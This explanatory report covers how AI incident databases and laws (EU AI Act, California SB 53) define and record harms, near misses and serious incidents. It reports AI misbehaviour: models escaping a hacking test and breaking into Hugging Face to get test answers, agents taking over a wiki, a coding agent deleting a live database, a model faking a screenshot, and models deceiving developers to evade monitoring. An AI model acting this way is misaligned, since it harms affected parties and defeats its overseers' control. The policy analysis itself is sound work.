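Editors can depart from any of these presumptions if a source documents a concrete event that meets the criteria for cause and harm. The exclusion for testing matters most to AI companies, whose staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. A model that deceives a simulated customer has harmed nobody. The exclusion stops applying when a test reaches real people or systems, as Anthropic's security tests did when Claude broke into three organisations.

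### Harms that are hard to establish

Some harms leave records, such as a medical file for a broken arm or a bank statement for a theft, but others may not. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, though they acknowledge that it is harder to assess and quantify than physical harm. They classify damage to a person's reputation, misinformation and hate speech as violations of rights, and damage to a company's reputation as harm to property. Harm to an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere. The same fake video of a candidate could therefore be classified differently in two countries.

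After classifying a harm, editors still need evidence that it happened. For political material, Atherton and McGregor tell them to look for a specific use of AI and a documented consequence. A false video of a candidate that leads to an official complaint is an incident, but an AI-generated attack image does not qualify merely because it is misleading or offensive. Clearly labelled parody usually falls outside the archive.

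The complaint is weak evidence of political harm. It shows that someone objected to the video, but not that any voter believed it or voted differently. An archive that relies on complaints will also over-represent victims who have the time and money to complain, and miss fakes so convincing that nobody questioned them.

Harm to shared information raises the same problem on a larger scale. The guide's label "epistemic integrity" covers cases in which AI seriously impairs a particular audience's or institution's ability to know, check or reason from reliable information. A narrower label, "information integrity", concerns the reliability of a particular record or channel, and editors should not add it every time misinformation appears. A covert influence campaign is an incident if a source describes a bounded operation and ties it to harm, while a warning that AI could produce propaganda is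 an issue. Dixon and Frase describe a fake image of an explosion at a US government building that briefly made the stock market dip. The case is unusually clear because the fall in prices gives a measure of harm that most false images lack.

Editors have to separate minor harm from ordinary inconvenience. An unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation can count as harm, but a user's annoyance or a chatbot's failure to answer does not. Atherton and McGregor ask whether there was a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself. How much it matters depends on the person affected. A suspended account may be a nuisance to a casual user but cost a small trader a week's income, so the same malfunction can count as harm in one case and not in another.

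### The argument for reporting near misses

Dixon and Frase argue that a mandatory reporting system should cover near misses as well as incidents. The general case for this, from older safety-critical industries, is that near misses are more common than accidents, have the same causes and let people learn with less harm.

In medicine, near misses outnumber accidents, but estimates of the ratio vary widely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine US industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm, or between four and five harmless events for each harmful one. It also cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses per harmful event, and *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions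 in large hospitals* cites one of about 7,700 per serious medical accident. Some of the difference arises because serious accidents are rarer than harmful events in general. The safety writer Heinrich proposed a famous ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major injury, which others came to call a "law", but *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that it was only an estimate. For chatbots, the ratio would depend heavily on whether a wrong answer that nobody acts on counts as a near miss.

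Near misses give useful warning only if they have the same causes as accidents, an assumption that safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, tested it on Dutch trains that had passed stop signals and found the same patterns of causes in near misses and accidents. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, mapped the factors in 16 French investigation reports on near misses. Factors that contributed to the danger and factors that protected against it were similar in number and appeared at similar levels of the system. They took this as support for the hypothesis, but also found signs that these factors may influence one another differently in near misses, accidents and normal work. Their sample was small and had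 no matching set of accidents.

Neither study is about AI. The hypothesis seems plausible for a self-driving car that runs a stop sign, since the software probably fails for the same reason whether the junction is empty or busy. It is less convincing for a chatbot that gives bad advice to thousands of people and harms a few who were already in distress. The harmless conversations would help explain why the chatbot gave the advice, but not why those few people followed it.

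A near miss lets people study a failure that has hurt nobody. Dixon and Frase add that near misses may give early notice of new risks and reveal what prevented the harm. People also have less reason to hide a near miss than a failure that caused harm. Wei and Heim report broad agreement in the research that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that the Basel II banking rules use near-miss data in managing risk. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that NASA runs and that removes reporters' names, has received more than two million reports since 1975. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI set up similarly easy reporting channels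 and use the reports to revise their tests, interfaces and instructions to operators.

### Volume, vagueness and burden

Dixon and Frase accept that too many reports can make a system useless, so they would leave hazards to voluntary reporting and keep issues and broader risks out of a mandatory system. But if near misses are hundreds of times as common as accidents, reports of them could also overwhelm a regulator, and routine events might crowd out the important ones. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, an October 2026 study of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, found that 1,551 had seen a near miss in the previous year. Of these, 47% had seen a miscount of instruments, sponges or needles, while only 16% had seen a near miss involving the surgical site, the procedure or the patient's position. A regulator could require reports only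 of near misses that might have caused grave harm, but someone would then have to judge how bad the harm would have been.

The term "near miss" is vague. Research on dangerous workplaces uses two definitions, according to *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace*. One covers only events, and the other also includes unsafe acts and conditions, which Dixon and Frase would call hazards. *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses* (2022) also finds several definitions in healthcare, many with different practical meanings.

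In Dixon and Frase's example, a self-driving car fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. They call this a near miss because chance prevented a collision. That is clearly right on a busy street, but on a farm road at three in the morning a collision was never likely. Their definition does not specify how likely the harm must have been. A company that had to report near misses would be the first to judge whether an event qualified, and an unclear rule would let it decide in its own favour. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

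*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to the concern about burden by arguing that adverse-event reporting costs little compared with other ways of regulating AI, particularly if the forms are short and electronic, and that it can prevent expensive accidents. This argument is persuasive for a system that receives a modest number of reports, but less so for near misses, which could multiply the number of forms many times. Experience in other fields suggests that many people would not fill them in. Only 478 of the 1,551 Chinese nurses who had seen a near miss formally reported one. Just 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined a confidential scheme modelled on the aviation one, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

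This evidence supports a narrow duty better than a broad one. Governments could require companies to report near misses that could easily have caused serious harm, define these with worked examples, and let companies report other near misses through a voluntary channel without penalties. Few governments have gone even this far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, based on public information up to 31 August 2026. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although California's law does cover one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

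### Safeguards that worked

The AIID's near-harm rule excludes most events in which a system's own safeguard prevented the harm. This helps a public archive because chatbots refuse dangerous requests and filters block harmful outputs all the time. If each of these events counted as near harm, entries on real failures would be hard to find.

But the rule discards useful evidence. A robot that shuts itself down after an abnormal movement may have the same fault as one that a worker has to unplug. If another manufacturer uses the same control software without the automatic shutdown, its robot could injure someone, and the archive would contain no warning. According to *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of videos from cars with driver-assistance systems, official reports mostly cover crashes that injured someone or damaged property, while footage of near misses shows both when a system comes close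 to failing and when it avoids a collision. Designers need examples of avoided collisions to learn which protections work.

The frequency of automatic shutdowns also matters. One in a year suggests a rare fault and a good safeguard, but ten in a week suggest that only the safeguard is preventing an injury, and that people should repair the robot before the safeguard fails. An archive of news reports cannot supply these figures, because a robot that stops itself rarely makes the news. If someone publishes the fault, AIID editors could file it as an issue, but that would not record how often the shutdowns happen. The manufacturer or the factory would have to log each shutdown and the robot's hours of operation, and share the totals.

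## How serious harm must be before a report is required

The EU AI Act requires providers to report only "serious incidents", so a provider has to judge how serious the harm was as well as whether an AI system caused it. A manufacturer does not have to report a robot that shuts itself down safely, or one that bruises a worker. California and New York require reports of different events, and for some of them the threshold is far higher.

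### The EU and OECD definitions

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads to any of four kinds of harm. The OECD has a similar category, the "serious AI incident", for the gravest AI incidents. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces both definitions, which the table summarises.

| Kind of harm | EU: serious incident | OECD: serious AI incident |
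|---|---|---|
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or group |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management or operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management and operation |
| Rights | Infringement of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws on fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
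| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

The OECD's definition creates no duty to report. It is somewhat wider than the definition in the EU's AI Act because it also names communities, labour rights and intellectual property, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects fair working conditions and intellectual property too. More importantly, the OECD applies the word "serious" to all four kinds of harm, while the Act omits it for rights.

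### Injuries, power cuts and damaged property

The Commission took its criteria for serious harm to health from EU guidance on medical devices, and the threshold is fairly low. The criteria include life-threatening illness, temporary impairment of a bodily function, a longer stay in hospital, and medical treatment that prevented such an impairment. A broken wrist would count. A psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant activities, including ordinary daily ones, so becoming too depressed to work would qualify but being upset for an evening would not. A footnote adds that providers should generally consider the scale, scope and monetary value of a harm, which is hard to reconcile with criteria that one patient's longer hospital stay can meet.

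A disruption to critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. Seriousness is easy to show, because the Commission's examples include any "disruption in social and economic activities", which most large power cuts would cause. Irreversibility is much harder to show. A disruption may count as irreversible if engineers have to rebuild physical structures or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available. Other examples are contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a railway junction that will take years to repair.

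Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid cuts off a city for two days before engineers restore power. The disruption is serious but reversible, so it falls outside this category even if businesses lose millions. If the same fault destroys a transformer that takes two years to replace, the disruption becomes irreversible. An operator without a spare transformer would therefore have to report the fault, while one with a spare might not. A death during the power cut would count separately as harm to health.

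Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The Commission does not treat the amount of damage as decisive, but the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If an automated forklift hits a van that cost €30,000, the loss should therefore exceed €1,500. Even if repairs cost €3,000, the damage is probably not serious if the van still drives.

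The floor is 5% of the purchase price, so a wrecked €400 bicycle passes, while €1 million of damage to a €40 million factory falls short of the €2 million needed. Providers should also consider an object's cultural value, the effect on people's livelihoods, the permanence of the damage and its effects on the surrounding area. These factors would help the owner of a cheap fishing boat more than the owner of the factory. The draft leaves open how the floor applies to an inherited object that nobody bought. Stolen money has no purchase price either, so it is unclear whether a father who sends his savings to a fraudster has suffered "serious harm to property".

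The criteria for environmental harm are less specific. The Commission refers to existing directives, whose factors include the original condition of the area, how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

### The missing word in the rights category

The Commission acknowledges that the Act does not require a rights infringement to be "serious". But because the reporting duty applies only to serious incidents, it argues that providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere" with Charter rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

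There is a good practical reason to require some level of severity. Data protection law protects a fundamental right, so a literal reading might require a report to a national authority when an AI system records one customer's address wrongly. The Commission warns that authorities would receive information about many events that require no action from them. However, the legislators wrote "serious" into the other three categories and left it out of the one on fundamental rights. The omission looks deliberate, and one could argue that they considered any breach of these obligations serious enough.

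The Commission's argument justifies reading "serious" into the clause, but not "on a large scale". An infringement can be grave even if it affects one person. A man who spends three weeks in jail because a biometric system wrongly identified him as a murder suspect has lost his liberty, even if the error happened only once. Under the health category, one injured patient is enough. The OECD's phrase "serious violation of human rights" could also cover the man in jail. The draft is therefore narrower than the OECD's definition on this point, although the Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible.

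This reading matters a great deal because, in several sectors, rights infringements are the only serious incidents that the AI Act requires companies to report. The Act limits its reporting duty in this way where other EU laws already impose equivalent duties, as they do on many banks and operators of critical infrastructure. It does the same for AI in medical devices. Some of those other laws go further than the Act by also requiring operators of essential services to report events that could have caused severe disruption but did not.

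The Commission gives examples of what would remain reportable under the AI Act in these sectors. A system that decides where to cut power during a shortage might use a stand-in for household income and systematically cut off poor areas. An insurer's system might infer genetic conditions from people's pharmacy purchases and raise their premiums without their consent. Both involve a pattern that affects many people. If the power system cut off one household for a discriminatory reason, the AI Act would probably not require a report, because the harm would not meet the "large scale" test.

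### One refused loan and a refused district

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, which the Act classes as a high-risk use. The system confuses a nurse with someone who has unpaid debts, and the bank refuses her a loan. The Commission lists misclassification among its examples of incidents. Its examples of indirect causation include a very similar case, in which a lender refuses a loan because a system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. The nurse's case therefore meets the tests for an incident and for causation.

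It is difficult to decide whether the harm requires a report. The error did not injure the nurse, disrupt any infrastructure or damage anything she owned, so only the rights category could apply. The error may have breached the data protection rule that personal data must be accurate, and under the Act's wording alone that could be enough to require a report. But the Commission reads the rights category as covering only large-scale interference, so one mistaken refusal does not qualify.

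Now suppose that the system had the right file but lowered the nurse's score because her surname is common in an ethnic minority. Discrimination is a graver wrong than a mix-up, but the bank still knows of only one refusal. The case is not reportable if "large scale" refers to the number of people already refused, but it may be if the term refers to everyone the rule would affect, because the system would mark down anyone with that surname. The Commission gives no number and does not settle which reading is right. Its example of a system that excludes people with "a name from a certain region" gives some support to the broader reading, since it describes a rule rather than a number of victims.

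Finally, the system refuses everyone from one district. This matches the Commission's example of people "living in certain neighbourhoods", so the provider should report it. But in another of the draft's examples, a model uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, and the refusals are discriminatory because of the link to ethnicity. The legal basis for a report would therefore be weaker if a data error led the system to refuse everyone in a wealthy, mixed district. Those refusals would be just as wrong, but the provider could argue that it had infringed no obligation protecting fundamental rights.

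Someone also has to notice the pattern, because each refusal looks like a single error. If the bank normally refuses 30% of applicants, the chance of it refusing ten ordinary applicants in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Ten refusals in a row from the same district are therefore strong evidence of a fault, even though few people would call ten loans "large scale". But the calculation works only if someone sorts the refusals by district and checks that the applicants' finances resemble those of other customers.

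If the same lender's system did this in three EU countries at once, it might also be a "widespread infringement", the Act's term for breaches that harm people's collective interests across several member states. On the Commission's reading, this label only shortens the reporting deadline. It does not lower the threshold for reporting, because the event must already be a serious incident.

### The status of the draft

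The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's page still carried only the draft at the end of May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final text by early December. The draft is incomplete. Its list of environmental harms ends in a bracketed ellipsis, and another bracketed ellipsis stands in place of an example about medical devices.

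The "large scale" test is the part of the Commission's draft guidance most open to challenge. Guidance can't amend the Act, and the EU's courts make the final decision on what the Act means. A provider that followed the draft and didn't report the case of the man in jail could cite it in its defence, but a court might still find that the provider should have reported the case.

### A separate category for the most advanced models

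Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the EU market, have a separate reporting duty. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, describes one way for these providers to comply.

The Code repeats the Act's four kinds of harm, specifies that health includes mental health, and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Exfiltration means that an unauthorised person, or the model itself, has accessed the weights or moved them out of secure storage. A report can be required even if nobody has been injured. The Commission's "large scale" test for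 rights does not formally apply here, because the draft guidance does not cover these models.

Whether a breach alone makes an incident "serious" is less certain. The Code lists breaches next to the other harms, which suggests that it does. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. A provider that wanted to keep a theft of weights quiet could rely on that glossary clause. The AI Office could reply that the Code requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and that stolen weights are plainly relevant to that risk.

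*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped during a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

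A break-in of this kind looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the event reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. As MLex (2026) explains, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

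The wording favours Küsters on the unreleased model, since OpenAI had not chosen to test it on Hugging Face. The exemption's purpose supports the opposite reading, because it makes sense to leave research alone while its effects stay inside the laboratory, and these effects did not. The Code also has providers track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release, although a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the Act. OpenAI informed the AI Office anyway.

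OpenAI also filed an EU report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, nobody had shown any theft or measurable harm, so the event fitted none of the categories that set a deadline. The Code mentions near misses only as background data that may accompany a report on something worse. A provider therefore probably has no duty to report an AI agent's harmless misbehaviour.

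### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of smaller models may report incidents but don't have to. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted law, any of these events is a "critical safety incident":

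- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

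The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity by the federal government, such as a lawful military strike, is exempt regardless of the number of deaths. An analysis for the California State Assembly of a late version of the bill also excluded falls in share value from property damage.

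California's thresholds produce odd results. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person breaks a finger as a result, because any bodily injury is enough. But if an attacker uses a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon that kills 40 people and seriously injures no one else, the developer apparently has no duty to report. The casualties fall short of the catastrophic threshold, and the attack involved no stolen weights, loss of control or deception of the developer. California also doesn't require developers to report a theft of weights that hurts nobody, although the EU's Code lists it as a serious breach.

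The deception category is the only one that does not require harm, but the model must deceive its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Lying to a customer is not enough. Arnold and Llerena mention a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which a model was supposed to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version. The model deceived an outside evaluator, not its developer, and a fake screenshot does not by itself show a greater risk of catastrophe.

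Even the Hugging Face break-in may not qualify. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass the test with stolen answers, but the models may also simply have used every available means to solve it. Public accounts in July did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for evaluations probably does not apply. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited. Pho's report that the law did not cover the hack is therefore plausible, but the law's wording leaves some room to disagree.

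Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it, and reporting is supposed to prompt that investigation. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Their case for a wider duty is strong because SB 53 requires only a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Their criteria would still leave developers a lot of discretion, since a company could decide that it had expected almost anything its model did.

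### Proposals to change the state laws

Arnold and Llerena found in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's law and New York's RAISE Act do. Developers therefore don't have to apply three different tests to one event, but any event missing from California's list is also missing from the other two.

California does not appear to have amended its definition by early December 2026. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists the state's AI safety laws as of 17 November and mentions no change to this part of SB 53. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 18 November the governor's office recommended expanding incident reporting, but its announcement contains no new definition (Governor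 of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

SB 53's procedure for updates would not close the gap. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers, but it is not required to do the same for the definition of a critical safety incident.

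### Which harms the laws cover

The table applies the AI laws to 12 cases. The answers are interpretations and leave aside the sector rules under which some reports go to other regulators. The column on high-risk systems follows the Commission's draft. The column on advanced models follows the Code and assumes the model is already on the EU market. "Outside scope" means the law would not normally cover the system.

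| Case | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most advanced models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory robot malfunctions and puts a worker in hospital | Yes | Yes, if such a model contributed | Only if a developer lost control of a frontier model |
| A person dies by suicide after long chatbot use | Outside scope | Yes, if a causal link is reasonably likely | No |
| An AI fault cuts a city's power for two days, with no injuries or lasting damage | No | No | No |
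| A bank's system refuses one applicant because of ethnicity | No, though the Act's wording suggests yes | Arguably | No |
| The system refuses everyone from a mostly minority district | Yes | Yes, if such a model contributed | No |
| An intruder copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Outside scope | Yes | No |
| A model hacks a company and causes $50 million in losses | Outside scope | Yes | Only if it also meets the deception test |
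| An attacker kills 40 people with a chemical weapon made with a model's expert help | Outside scope | Yes | No |
| The same attack kills 60 people | Outside scope | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, with no other harm | Outside scope | No clear category | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A fraudster uses a cloned voice to take a father's savings | Outside scope | Unclear | No |
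| A passer-by stops a robot just before it injures someone | No | No | No |

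## Who decides in public databases

No law determines what the AI Incident Database (AIID) or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) must record, so the AIID's editors and AIM's software select the entries. In April 2026 both databases recorded the same event, in which an AI agent deleted a company's data.

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a coding agent from Cursor was working on a test version of PocketOS's system on 24 April when it deleted the live database and its backups. The agent, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had used an access token with broad permissions at Railway, the service that stored the data. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the deletion in a social media post, and technology news sites reported it.

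### Submission and editing in the AIID

The AIID's web form for submitting a news story asks for the article's address, title, author, dates and full text. If the archive already has a record of the event, the submitter enters its number. Otherwise an editor has to decide whether the event deserves a new record. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions for this, and the PocketOS story answers most of them easily:

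1. Is there a specific event? Yes, a deletion at a named company on a known date.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? Yes, Cursor's agent.
3. Did the system help cause the harm? Yes, because the agent carried out the deletion.
4. Was there harm or credible near harm? Yes, the deletion disrupted PocketOS and its customers.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essential facts, and the editor must be able to express any doubt without turning the record into speculation.

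The fifth question takes the most judgement here. The record has three articles attached, and at least two of them draw on Crane's post. Crane was well placed to know the data was gone, but also had a reason to blame the suppliers, since the AIID lists PocketOS and Crane as the agent's deployers. Atherton and McGregor prefer to base a new record on a court filing, regulator's notice or company disclosure, or on independent reporting with clear sources. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. For this record, the editor attached the articles and linked to Crane's post in the editor's note, a field for clarifications.

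The editor then writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. For an accusation or a pending lawsuit, the editor uses "allegedly" or "reportedly". If a company admits an event, the editor states it directly but remains cautious about any blame the company disputes. The editor reports a court's or regulator's finding as a finding, but still calls the conduct "alleged" if a company settles without admitting to it.

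These rules follow from the guide's principle that the AIID records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim. The principle makes sense for a small organisation that cannot demand a company's logs or question witnesses. If the editors waited for a court to settle the facts, they would leave out many recent cases and any that never reach a court. But unproven accusations appear next to established events, and anyone who only counts the entries will treat the two alike. The guide warns that a title does not establish legal liability or technical cause, though this may not reassure a company named in one.

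Editors can revise a record after publication. They attach later articles but rewrite the description only if new information changes the essential event, the harm or the part AI played. Atherton and McGregor ask them to correct errors openly and to add a note explaining any change in what the record covers. If a core premise is discredited, for instance because a forensic report turns out to be forged, editors should revise the record to show the doubt, or in some cases reclassify or remove it. Each record has a "View History" link.

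### How AIM labels the same story

AIM's process, as the OECD describes it, has five main steps:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI topics.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards.
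3. A larger model, GPT-4o, checks the remaining events and labels them as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
4. The same two models classify each article from its own text. If the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one.
5. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its country.

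The software then compares the new entry with existing ones and groups those that appear to cover the same event.

The OECD's record on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), differs from the AIID's in several ways.

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A named editor, Daniel Atherton | Language models |
| Claim that the agent deleted the data | "Reportedly" in the title, fact in the description | Fact |
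| Claim that it ran Claude Opus 4.6 | "Reportedly" in the description | Fact |
| Explanation | The agent used a token with broad permissions | The agent misinterpreted a routine task |
| Consequences | Disruption, after which Railway helped recover data | A 30-hour outage and significant data loss |
| Reason for inclusion | None stated | Harm to property and to communities that rely on the service |

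The most important difference is that AIM's entry leaves out the recovery of the data, so someone who read only that entry would probably think PocketOS had lost its records for good. The models write the summary when the event enters AIM, so they may have written it before the data was recovered. However, AIM gives a reason for its label, while the AIID's record doesn't explain how the editor answered the five questions.

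### What a majority of articles can establish

In the OECD's example of the fourth step, the models first label an event an incident. They classify two of the three articles about it as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard.

Suppose that an automated bus brakes too late and a passenger breaks an arm. A local newspaper reports the injury, while two national newspapers discuss whether such buses are safe without mentioning the injury. Each article may get a sensible label, but the combined label is wrong. The OECD defines an incident by actual harm, so one reliable report of a broken arm is enough to establish one, and the other two articles don't contradict that report.

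A majority vote corrects random mistakes better than shared ones. If each of three labels has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But news articles often repeat one another. If three articles rely on the same mistaken source, or the model misreads all three in the same way, counting them separately adds nothing. For PocketOS, two articles based on Crane's post would count as two votes. A majority can therefore show how most of the coverage presented an event, but it can't establish what happened.

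Some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the vote. In early June 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an implant that partly restored a blind patient's sight as an "AI incident". The generated explanation described this as harm to health "in a positive sense". The monitor also labelled a South Korean city's flood-warning cameras a hazard because they might prevent harm. The explanation under an entry on Anthropic's warning about AI that improves itself was about Japan's dependence on foreign technology. The explanations make such errors easy to spot, though the last example shows that an explanation may not be about the listed event.

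The OECD has since changed the system. On 1 December the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) described it as a "media discourse monitor", which is more accurate than the earlier "monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources". Explanations now mention "Beneficial Use" and "Complementary Information", which are not in the published method. "Beneficial Use" would presumably cover the eye implant. Other problems remain. AIM recorded as a hazard a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, the kind of prediction that AIID editors presume is not an incident. It also counted as actual harm a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network.

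Such cases are common because much of the news about AI risk does not describe an event. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI risk news, included a random sample of 2,000 AI-related reports labelled by two people, with a third settling disagreements. Only 193 described a concrete event, while 407 discussed risks more generally and 1,400 did not concern risk. A classifier that often mistakes discussion for a hazard will therefore add many doubtful entries.

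The OECD's methodology page gives inconsistent figures for how many incidents and hazards AIM adds each day, about 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. The true figure appears to lie between them, since AIM listed about 15,642 entries on 6 June and 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of 3,891 in 178 days, or about 22 a day. The OECD showed a total of about 16,379 in mid-July, which suggests that the rate rose from roughly 19 a day before then to between 22 and 23 afterwards. These are net figures, and the OECD is reclassifying entries from before November 2024, which could affect the total.

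### How far classifiers agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two classifiers with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two people agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

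Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID when it held just over 750 incidents, along with two taxonomies that researchers had applied to some of them. One, from the research centre CSET, covered the harms in 214 incidents. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covered the technical causes of 188. The review gives no kappa score, but it reports that CSET reduced disagreement by refining its definitions and examples. It adds that CSET could not remove disagreement entirely, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the work.

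Intangible harms were especially difficult, because it is often unclear whether they happened or only might have. In one AIID incident, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues consider this a danger to society but find it unclear whether any individual viewer was a victim. The taxonomy of technical causes deals with such doubt by marking each cause as "known" or "potential" and keeping the passage and reasoning behind each choice. These records let others see why people disagreed, though they don't resolve the disagreement.

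CSET had two people classify each incident independently, then had colleagues review the results and recheck a random selection, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The database also publishes individual annotators' answers, for example in *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents this way between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped.

Many of the incidents the AIID's editors accepted did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. In information and communication, 59 of 82 incidents met the definition, compared with 6 of 15 in education and 14 of 16 in law enforcement. The choice of definition can therefore change which sectors appear to have the most trouble with AI.

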